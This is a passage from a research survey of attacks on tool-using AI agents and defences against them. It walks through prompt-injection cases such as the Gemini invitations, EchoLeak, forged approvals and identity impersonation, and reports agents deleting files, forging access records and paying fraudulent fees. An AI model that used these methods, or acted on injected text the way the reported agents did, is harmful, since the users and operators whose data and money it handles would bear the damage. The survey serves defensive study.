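| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before separate components carry it out | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
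| CaMeL, no policy | Uses a model without tools to read untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and their arguments by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between data | 0.0% |

Instruction injections succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time in all of these settings, including 0.2% with no added defence. GPT-5.2 may still be vulnerable to other injected instructions, because AgentDojo's attacks had been public since 2024, and the forged messages and near targets in other studies succeeded far more often than familiar attacks did. The data injections were both new and different in kind, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to their success.

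The detailed results explain why two of the defences failed. Prompt Guard flagged 34.9% of the instruction injections and none of the data injections, which contained no wording it had learned to recognise. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data injections because the agent's actions still matched the user's request. It referred the other 14 to a human, but for 13 of them it gave reasons other than the planted data, which would have misled a reviewer who followed them up.

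CaMeL's normal setting did worse than its design implied because a programming error sometimes dropped the record of where data came from. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. The strict setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. Randomised field names and Progent kept task completion above 80% while stopping about half the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

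The success rates also include false answers to the user as well as wrong tool calls, so a 49.1% success rate does not mean that half the attacks moved money or data.

### The Gemini calendar invitations

An earlier demonstration shows how long poisoned text can keep affecting a conversation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. In most of their 14 scenarios, the attacker put hostile text in the title of an invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini fetched the title and the text entered its context.

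Nassi and colleagues use "context poisoning" more broadly than DeepTeam does. Their invitation titles contained both instructions and false background about what the user had asked Gemini to do. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how hostile text enters and stays in a session than about the effect of a false fact alone.

The researchers call the basic attack short-term context poisoning, because it affects a single session. It made Gemini promote a fundraising project and read out abusive messages. The same initial attack also made Gemini use other tools to delete calendar events, open the windows and turn on the boiler in a researcher's home, and start a video call that showed the user to the attacker. The researchers used only their own accounts.

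Some of these actions happened only after the user's next message, which could be as simple as a thank-you. By then Gemini had already answered the question about the calendar, and the user had no reason to connect the new action with an invitation. Google's design prevented the calendar component from starting other components, but the main model received that component's output and could start them itself.

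Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement for the paper, Google described extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injections. It said it had deployed these protections to all users before the study was published. The researchers estimated that a set of mitigations could reduce the risk of every scenario to medium or lower, based on rescoring how difficult the attacks would become rather than repeating them against Google's fixes.

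### False information that outlasts a session

Short-term poisoning ends with the session unless the agent saves the false information. Gemini has a long-term memory called "Saved Info" that it can use in later conversations, so a false statement an attacker gets into that memory is still there in the next session. Nassi and colleagues included this threat in their risk assessment but relied on someone else's earlier demonstration.

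In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested the risk in Claude Code and Codex. Both agents load text files that contain a user's preferences and project notes. The researchers placed hostile text in these files and found that it could influence the current session and later ones. In early trials, they had difficulty getting the agents to write hostile text into the files, so their main experiments began with the text already there, as it might be if a user had copied a configuration from a public website. They planted instructions rather than false facts, so the results show that hostile text can persist in memory across sessions, but not how readily an agent would accept a saved false claim about an approval.

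An attacker can also reach later users without changing the agent's memory. In Milliman's fictional travel assistant, the false notice about hotel licences was in a database record, which the assistant read again for each new customer. For the expenses assistant, a false note in one claim affects only that claim, but a false entry in a shared list of approved suppliers could affect every employee who relied on it.

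### Keeping provenance outside the text

Provenance is a record, kept outside the text, of where a piece of data came from. If the only record is a label within the text, an attacker can write the same label. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found this weakness in how some coding agents shorten long conversations. When the context gets too long, the harness has a model summarise the history and then continues from the summary.

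Dabirsiaghi planted a forged approval from the user in material the agent would read, such as project documentation. Five harnesses converted the whole history into plain text before summarising it, with the roles written as ordinary labels. Their summaries presented the forged approval as the user's own statement in 87% to 100% of tests. Four other harnesses kept each message's role in a separate field that outside content couldn't alter, and the attack failed in every test. The forged text often appeared in their summaries too, but as something the agent had read in a document.

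Most of the experiments used each harness's real summarising code in an artificial set-up. A live test covered one complete product, a coding agent called pi. The agent ran the attacker's command in about half the runs that contained the forged approval and in none of the runs without it.

A harness can also check a summary against its own records. Dabirsiaghi's check compared every statement that a summary attributed to the user with the harness's record of the user's messages. It caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. A written warning to the summarising model stopped only 13% to 25% of them. Losing track of a claim's source can have a large effect on its own. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) gave monitoring models notes claiming that a risky action was authorised. When the notes no longer named the claim's source or marked it as unverified, one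 model's approval rate rose from 5% to 60%.

If a defence has a reliable record of where data came from, it can block the data because of its origin without interpreting the wording. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a test of 24 attacks in which a keyword scanner let 62.5% through, mostly because the attackers had disguised the sensitive terms. Two methods that tracked the data's origin let none through.

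Provenance alone can't establish whether a statement is true. If the expenses assistant ignored everything in an email, it would also ignore a manager's genuine emailed approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base an informal impossibility argument on this. An attacker can always claim something that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects every such claim will sometimes reject a true one. The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claims.

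### Fetching facts from the system that owns them

The expenses assistant can check for an approval in the company's approvals database, which is the authoritative record. The check is safest in the payment system. Before sending any amount above £500, that system can use the claim number to query the database itself and block the payment if it finds no approval. This works even if the false note has misled the model. Amit recommends the same approach for the travel agent, where the booking system should confirm that a transaction exists instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

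The payment system has to run a new query, because if it prompts the model to confirm that an approval is present, the model may reread the fake result in its context.

The same applies to values the agent copies from a document. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attacker can leave an agent's plan intact and change only the bank account that receives a transfer. To prevent this, the model can pass the account number by reference, giving the payment system the employee's staff number so that the system looks up the account in the payroll records. The payment system then doesn't use an account number from an attachment.

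When the agent must choose a recipient from what it reads, the harness can restrict which sources the recipient may come from. If the user did not name the recipient, *SPILLWAY* (2026) generally accepts it only if a trusted tool returned it in a field meant for identities and it does not also appear in free text. An address that appears only in the body of an email would fail this test.

A reference is still vulnerable if an attacker can guess it. The web agents that Choi and colleagues attacked already referred to buttons by numeric identifier, but the attacker reused the purchase button's real identifier. When the researchers replaced the numbers with random codes, the success rate of attacks on web page data fell to 0% on all six models if the attacker did not know the code, but was 60% to 100% if the attacker guessed it correctly.

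Random codes also did not fully protect the agent when it had to process a whole list. An attacker could add a fake transaction to an account history, and the agent would include it in the total even though its field names lacked the right code. Software can avoid this by calculating the total from the original records, without giving the list to the model.

Fetching a fact again doesn't help if the attacker has changed the source. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), nine models queried a database containing a fabricated claim about a program's security, and they accepted the claim in all 269 completed trials. The main tests used a direct yes-or-no question, which may have made acceptance more likely. Models rarely accepted poisoned entries that recommended obviously insecure code, but a false approval would have no such obvious flaw. If an employee can write to the approvals database, a new query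 will return the employee's own entry, so the company also has to control who can record an approval.

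## Tests of identity claims and access rights: permission escalation

In permission escalation, the attacker lies about who is asking. The lie can affect whether the model accepts the false identity, what the model will attempt, and what the company's systems allow. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a model may accept the false identity and still refuse the request, or it may attempt a payment that the payment system then rejects.

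*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured attempted and completed actions separately. In its simulated tasks, actions such as issuing a payment needed a signed authorisation. When the authorisation was invalid, Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool verified each authorisation itself and carried out none of these requests, so the lack of completed actions isn't evidence that any model recognised an invalid authorisation. Counting only completed actions would have made Llama and Claude look equally safe.

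### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that someone without those rights induces to use them on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, long before language models. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses it with a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a person or program and a resource it may use:

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

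For example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The assistant can open the database because it needs access for administrative work. If the assistant answers, the employee gets the salaries without breaking into anything.

The false finance director exploits the same gap. Suppose the expenses assistant connects to the payment system with its own credentials, which allow payments of any size. A junior employee poses as the director and tells the assistant to pay the £4,800 claim. If the model accepts the identity, it concludes that someone senior enough has approved the payment and calls the payment tool. The payment system confirms that the credentials belong to the assistant and permit payments, then sends the money. No system checks the login record, which has the employee's real name.

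If the harness instead attaches the sender's login to every tool call, the assistant acts with the sender's rights. The model makes the same mistake and the same call, but the payment system rejects the payment because the junior employee can't approve one of that size. The false identity may still do some harm, because the model could tell the supposed director confidential things that are already in its context.

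Having an agent act with its user's rights doesn't help when the user is honest and has the rights the attacker wants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such a case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a payment request. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The payment service receives valid credentials and cannot detect that the request came from an email.

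### When a model tests its own user

Some models can be talked into accepting a false identity. In September 2026, Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, reported an experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. The conversations followed the same basic steps, with some extra questions for Llama:

1. The user claimed to be one of the model's developers, without offering any proof.
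2. The user asked the model to write ten questions that would separate a real developer from an ordinary user.
3. The user submitted detailed answers, prepared elsewhere from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.
4. The model judged whether the answers verified the claim.

All five models rejected the user's claim to be a developer when the user only asserted it. Claude also refused to write a test, because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, graded the answers and accepted the claim. Qwen and Mistral asked some questions about non-public details, although they had no record to check the answers against.

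Abbas and Xu then asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verified status changed anything. Qwen had just welcomed the user back to the development team, but both models denied that the user had gained any permissions or access. Llama claimed it could see its hidden settings and described cloud servers, although it was running on a Windows computer. It still refused to reveal server names or passwords for other software.

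The study reports one outcome per model, not a success rate. The successful deception took several turns, so the more relevant result for single-turn attacks is that the bare claim failed on all five models.

### From a verdict to a payment

A model's statement that access hasn't changed doesn't show that a false identity is harmless. The models in the experiment had no tools to run, so their verdicts couldn't grant any access. Their answers only described access, and Llama's account of its settings shows that a model can describe its own situation wrongly.

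An agent's harness may act on the model's judgement about who the user is. It might save a summary that lists the user as the verified finance director, which later steps would treat as established fact. Or the payment tool might have a field for the requester's name, which the model fills in. In either case, the software that decides what to allow would use the model's mistake about identity as an input. Abbas and Xu describe how this could happen but did not observe it.

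They recommend that no text written by a user or a model should create or change a trusted identity. The system should store each role with a record of who issued it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires, and the model should not be able to edit that record.

### Identity claims against agents with tools

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes attacks on agents that had working email, chat and file access, including one in which an agent acted on a false identity. A researcher changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to match the name of the agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and the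 researcher was able to reassign administrative access.

Other attempts failed. An agent dismissed fake authority tags in more than 14 variations. Two other agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they relied on confirmation from the owner's Discord account, which an impostor in control of that account would also have given. Several researchers had also failed to impersonate the first agent's owner before one found the method that worked. These are case studies, so they don't show how often an identity claim succeeds.

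An agent may obey a message that claims authority for reasons other than the claim. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, put a record in an agent's memory that claimed high authority and ordered the agent to delete its files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the delete command in every trial, compared with 0%, 36% and 62% of baseline trials, respectively, without the false authority. But in a separate test, all ten models also issued the command after a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority. Much of the attack's success therefore came from the models' readiness to act on whatever was in memory. The system prompt in these tests did not forbid deletion.

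The result also depended heavily on wording and scoring. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 models, the average rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule Leong fixed in advance, which counted a command only if it named the protected folder. Counting any delete command raised the average to 20.2%.

Zhu and colleagues found no consistent effect from identity labels either. They showed models a false claim, with or without a label presenting its source as verified. With the label, Claude Sonnet 5 still never chose the protected action, Llama 4 Maverick still chose it 98.3% of the time, and Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero. A label that conferred no authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, so the model may have been reacting to the presence or format of the extra text.

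A test of permission escalation therefore needs a control that makes the same request without the identity claim. It should also score the agent's actions, as AgentDojo does. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated support desk, failing the agent if the refund log contains any refund issued without verifying the customer. Its tasks run over several turns, so they too are only indirect evidence about single-turn attacks.

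### Defining escalation by what the request needs

In January 2026, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, proposed a definition that doesn't mention identity, and built an access-control system on it. For a user's request q, let T_q be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ for which:

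τ ∉ T_q

An action includes its arguments, so paying £480 on a £430 claim is outside the set, even though the assistant is allowed to pay either amount. The definition therefore covers most of what other researchers call goal redirection, as well as cases where someone lies about who they are.

It is hard to know what belongs in T_q. Ji and colleagues assume an oracle, a hypothetical source that always gives the right answer, and acknowledge that the set is often unknown in advance. There may also be more than one valid set. If an employee asks whether a claim has been approved, the assistant could query the approvals database or email the manager. Either would be enough, so neither is strictly necessary, and it is unclear whether doing both would count as escalation.

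Read literally, the definition can also conflict with the operator's rules. When an employee asks for payment of a claim, the assistant can pay it without looking up the approval, so the lookup would count as an escalation even though the operator requires it. A sensible reading has to allow steps that the operator's rules require. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes inferring helpful steps from inventing new authority, but notes that this distinction is hard to apply when the user's intent is ambiguous.

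The definition has a larger gap, as the example of the false finance director shows. The junior employee asks for a £4,800 payment, so making that payment is exactly what the request needs. Ji and colleagues do count malicious users as attackers. In their smart-home example, a guest's command to open the front door is attached to the owner's request to read some messages. The definition covers this case because opening the door is outside what the owner asked for, but it would not cover a guest who simply asked for the door to be opened.

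The definition of the confused deputy covers that case because it compares the action with the user's rights. The table includes other cases that the definition does not cover.

| What happens | Beyond what the request needs? | Beyond the user's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| A junior employee posing as the director asks for £4,800, and the assistant pays | No | Yes |
| The real director asks for a summary of an invoice, and the assistant pays it | Yes | No |
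| A junior employee asks about a claim's status, and the assistant pays it | Yes | Yes |
| An employee asks for payment, and the assistant looks up the approval first | Disputed | No |

An agent's action should be both within the user's rights and necessary for the request. The user's rights are easier to check because a company normally has a record of them, whereas a person or system has to infer what a request needs.

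Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to. An agent that emails the whole finance team on its own initiative would meet the formal definition but fall outside the attacks they study.

### Eight agent designs with the same model

The software around a model affects how easily an attacker can confuse its permissions. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues ran eight agent designs on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so that differences between them would come from features such as planning, memory and tool access. The agents answered 91 factual research questions while the researchers applied 14 classes of attack.

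A run counted as a security break if, for example, the agent called a forbidden tool or adopted an attacker's goal. Another kind of break was a "wrong-principal action", in which the agent treated input from someone without authority as a higher-ranking instruction, or acted under the wrong identity or permissions. Such actions made up 27% of all breaks.

Attacks that confused the agent's authorisation had an average break rate of 0.54 across designs, compared with 0.47 for poisoned retrieval results and 0.44 for manipulation of the agent's plan. Only attacks that ran up the operator's costs had a higher rate, at 0.62. Across all attack classes, the average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph, which uses a structured sequence of steps, to 0.51 for AutoGPT. Designs with broader tool access and more retries tended to have higher break rates.

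The researchers introduced each attack gradually over several turns, without resetting the agent, so the study is only indirect evidence about single-turn attacks. The 0.54 figure is not the chance that one message from a false finance director would work. The results are also inconsistent, because the paper labels all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which under its own rules requires a break rate of at least 30%, but gives an average below 20% for that attack. The ordering of the designs may still be informative, but the exact rates need caution.

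### Taking identity from the session

The harness should take the sender's identity from the authenticated session created at login by the company's system, and pass it to the tools without going through the model. The expenses assistant's payment tool would then have a field for the claim number but none for the person asking. Role labels in the context are not a substitute. *When Context Gets Root* reported in August 2026 that if the harness mislabels content, a permission check may treat that content as the user's approval.

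Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested the danger of letting the model choose whose data to use. Their tool held data for several customers and took a customer's identifier as an argument. It correctly checked that the caller's credentials covered that customer, but the credentials covered more than one customer, so the check also passed when the model used the wrong identifier. Given a plausible pretext, models passed the wrong identifier in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned the wrong customer's data in all 26.

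The researchers then removed the argument and took the permitted customers from the credentials, so the model could no longer make the request through the tool. In 12 of 56 trials, agents still bypassed the restriction by forging the record of which customers they could access, because it was stored where they could change it. The record therefore needs a digital signature that the tool can verify. If an employee works for several customers, the tool can offer a list of them and reject any other choice.

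### Checking rights at each tool

Each tool also has to check whether the sender may make that particular call. Common software for building agents leaves this to the developer. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic (*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a given amount or account is allowed.

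In a demonstration on a simulated payment system, a script issued a tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call under its default settings, but an added check against a list of verified accounts blocked the same call. The script stood in for a deceived model, so the demonstration tests the software rather than how easily a model is fooled.

A check on rights can confirm that the right people approved a payment, but not that the claim behind it is true. Zhu and colleagues measure how much protection an approval rule gives by counting the signers an attacker would have to compromise. They call this number the authority cut:

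κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q that can authorise action x

If any one manager can approve a £4,800 claim, κ is 1, and a single stolen manager's account is enough to approve a false claim. If approval requires any two of three managers, κ is 2. This assumes that managers don't share credentials and that honest managers don't sign false claims. Stricter rules may obstruct legitimate work. In one experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

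### Limiting credentials to the task

An attacker can steal an agent's credential and use it elsewhere, a threat that *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists alongside the confused deputy. Credentials that expire within minutes and cover a single task limit how long a thief can use them and for what. The paper also requires every agent in a chain to hold authority that traces back to a person's grant, so that a second agent can't gain rights the user never gave the first.

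Limiting an agent's credential to its task helps protect honest users. When a finance director asks for a summary of invoices, the harness can issue a credential that permits only reading. If text in an invoice then leads the agent to attempt a payment, the payment system rejects it, even though the director could have made the same payment personally.

A narrow credential doesn't prevent actions that fall within its limits but that the user didn't want. In Leong's tests, a component with a valid credential for part of a file system caused deletions inside that part in 31 of 42 trials. Similarly, if an employee asks only when an approved claim will be paid, an assistant with a credential for paying that claim could still pay it immediately.

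## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Researchers have found thousands of live web pages containing text aimed at AI agents, but much less evidence of agents acting on it. A hidden instruction shows that someone wanted to influence an agent or was curious whether it would work. To confirm harm, an investigator also has to show that an agent read the text and obeyed it.

### Text planted on the open web

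Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

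Website operators planted 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in content that other people supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar contributions, where a stranger could plant text on a legitimate site.

To study what the authors wanted, Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Some had more than one purpose:

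- 8,894 tried to disrupt the agent, mostly by asking for random or meaningless output.
- 4,093 tried to stop agents from reusing personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by getting them to include a telltale word in a form.
- 1,521 promoted a product, website or job candidate.
- 13 asked for secrets or for the system prompt.

Many of these authors were trying to keep automated visitors away from their content, not to harm the people using the agents.

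Google scanned several snapshots of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to deter agents. Google found a small number meant to steal data and several meant to delete a user's files, but it judged them unsophisticated and thought many were experiments.

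Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the page's plain text followed it most often, in 8.0% of runs. Injections succeeded less often when models received the page's underlying code, partly because the code was too long for some of them to process. The models had no tools, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

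### Attempts at fraud

In April 2026, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint described ten prompt injections found on live websites (Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). One gave an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained a command to delete what appeared to be a backup folder. A third imitated a system message and directed agents to a website's administration page.

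Sewani presents the ten injections as evidence that attackers are actively using the technique, but identifies no victims. Some of the ten look like jokes or puzzles. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is labelled "AI funnies". One page combines a request for a secret key with an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking game.

He also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections in their study, but no evidence of coordination. People can copy a well-known phrase without working together.

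In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*. It describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden text for AI systems that review advertisements. The text announced new system instructions and stated that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had deceived an ad-review system in use.

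In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. In the first, a website posed as documentation for a Python library. Hidden text told coding agents that an error had occurred because the user needed a $3 licence key, and gave payment instructions. An agent could treat the payment as a routine step in fixing the code. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. The agent made the payment with 4 of them.

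Those payments took place in a sandbox with no real money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, and the site also displayed its payment options to human visitors. The wallet's history therefore doesn't show that an agent paid.

The second campaign promoted a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. Access to a trusted source protected the models, much as checking the approvals database would protect the expenses assistant from a false note.

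### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents, which put the attacker's text and confidential data in the same context.

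The first boundary to fail was Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections. Damianakis and Psounis explain that the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient rather than to Copilot, and presented them as routine steps. It also asked the reader not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. The classifier treated the email as ordinary office correspondence.

The separation between outside content and internal data also failed, because an outsider's email could influence what Copilot did with the company's documents. The data could then leave the company through Copilot's answer, which could include an image whose web address contained confidential text. The user's browser would send that text to the attacker when it loaded the image.

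EchoLeak put at risk any data Copilot could retrieve for that user, including emails, files and chat messages. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and no theft of data through EchoLeak has been confirmed.

Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas, their six-class scheme, to classify EchoLeak and 12 other publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. None used more than three classes. In many incidents, the way the text reached the agent mattered more than its wording. In an attack on GitHub Copilot, for example, a plain instruction in a source-code comment was enough to run commands on a developer's computer.

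### Flaws reported in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer and take requests through messaging apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, first released in March 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April. An advisory reports an exploitable flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

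Eleven of the advisories, or 2.3%, concerned text such as channel names, log entries and file paths that entered the model's context as if it were harmless. An outsider can often choose the wording of this text, though developers tend to see it as labels that the software produces. An employee who submits a claim to the expenses assistant, for example, also chooses the attachment's file name. If the harness screens the attachment but copies its name straight into the context, the employee can put a false approval in the name.

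Another 119 advisories concerned incoming messages. The recurring cause was that OpenClaw identified trusted senders by details that people can change on the messaging platform. This is permission escalation against ordinary software, because the false identity passes the check against the list of permitted senders before the model reads the message.

The advisories also covered a malicious "skill", a package of instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of a session and trusts as much as it trusts its operator. The skill led the agent to install malware in two stages without triggering OpenClaw's checks on commands.

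Researchers file advisories about flaws that a project can fix, and no patch to OpenClaw would stop a model from treating a false statement as true. The small share of advisories about context therefore doesn't mean that hostile text is a minor risk for OpenClaw.

### What attackers try

Damianakis and Psounis also combined twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which entrants tried to manipulate a simulated email assistant. The benchmark templates typically combined three techniques from two of the six PIAtlas classes, and 77% used only one or two classes.

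The competition entrants could observe the assistant's defences and revise their messages. Their templates used a different mix of classes from the benchmark templates.

| PIAtlas class | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|
| F1, instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| F2, structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| F3, obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| F4, social engineering | 29% | 67% |
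| F5, scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| F6, output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Four agent benchmarks often used to test defences, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, each cover only two to four of the classes. None has a template for scenario framing, so a defence could do well on all four without being tested against an attack that puts the agent in a fictional situation. Obfuscation is almost absent from them too, although more than two-thirds of the competition templates used it.

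The competition sample includes failed attempts, so the table shows which attacks people tried, whether or not they worked. The sample also comes from a single contest about email. Obfuscation may have been popular because entrants were trying to get past that contest's detectors, and attackers facing other defences might use other methods.

### Why 2% is not the risk to a deployed system

About 2% of the distinct submissions to two competitions, LLMail-Inject and SaTML CTF, achieved their objective. In SaTML CTF, entrants tried to extract a secret from a chatbot. The 2% is a share of messages, not of attackers or targets, so an entrant who found a working message after 49 failures would still have a success rate of 2%.

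Outside a competition, the attacker could send that message to everyone who uses the same assistant. The corpus counts identical submissions only once, so it doesn't reflect this kind of reuse. If an attacker needed fifty attempts to find a weakness in the expenses assistant, they might be able to use it again just as easily for the next false claim.

Other differences could lower the risk. Competition entrants can experiment without consequences, whereas a company might suspend an employee's account after a few suspicious claims. Someone who hides text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it, and so can't improve it after each failure.

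To estimate the risk to a deployed system from the 2% figure, an operator would also need to know how many people attack it, how often they try, whether they see the results, and what the agent can do if an attack succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the difference between success per attempt and success per target with preliminary tests on newer models, in which an automated attacker revised AgentDojo's injections. They say the attacker succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks, but don't give a number.

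### Matching the cases to the four attacks

Most of the recorded cases fit more than one of the four attacks. The table gives the closest match for each.

| Case | Closest match | Also involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages asking for random numbers | Goal redirection | System override, if the text claims to cancel the operator's rules | Text on live pages |
| Fake system message pointing to an administration page | System override | Goal redirection | Text on a live page |
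| Scam advertisement with a false validation | System override | Context poisoning | Text on a live page, no known success |
| Fake $3 licence | Context poisoning | Goal redirection | Payments by 4 of 26 models in a sandbox |
| Fake DeBank site | Context poisoning | System override | Errors by 2 of 26 models in tests |
| EchoLeak | Goal redirection | Context poisoning, through the compliance pretext | Working attack by researchers, since fixed |
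| Changeable sender details in OpenClaw | Permission escalation | None | Reported flaws |

Permission escalation appears only in the OpenClaw case, probably because most of the other evidence comes from web pages. Someone who posts a page has no account with the agent's operator, so they can't directly impersonate a user. Impersonation is easier through a chat or email account.

No case in the table consists only of a false fact. The scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of commands, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. A page with a false price or a false claim of approval wouldn't match. The scans may therefore have missed most context poisoning, and they can't show how common direct commands are compared with other attacks.

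### Which attacks go unrecorded

An attack enters the record only if someone notices it. If the expenses assistant pays a false claim, the log shows a valid payment to a real employee, and the company may never investigate. Obvious failures are easier to find, so the record probably overrepresents crude attacks.

Websites can show hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawlers that build public archives. Common Crawl, one such archive, also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

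The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking. OpenClaw received 73 advisories in a coordinated audit that ended in mid-February 2026, 150 more by the end of that month and another 247 by mid-April. OpenClaw was attracting more researchers during this period, so the increase doesn't show that it was becoming less secure.

Forcepoint, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks they describe, and each mentions its own products in its report. The planted text is real, but the companies chose which examples to publish and have a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. Zscaler, for instance, says its sandbox tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact".

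Later summaries can exaggerate further. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaigns described in the Zscaler report caused financial losses. Zscaler had documented no loss by any agent's user. Anyone who counted incidents from such entries would include this as a confirmed theft.

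## Training trials: teaching models which instructions outrank others

Controls on the server can't stop a plain-English notice that withdraws the £500 limit. The model determines whether the assistant obeys the notice, and the model's developer can change that through training. The training presents the model with thousands of conflicts between sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranking source.

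### How the training works

The developer writes two incompatible instructions and assigns them to different sources. For the expenses assistant, the system message could require a recorded approval while the user's message says to pay without one. The correct reply is to look up the approval. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce that reply. In preference training, it sees a correct and an incorrect reply to the same conflict and learns to favour the correct one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader rewards those that follow the higher-ranking instruction.

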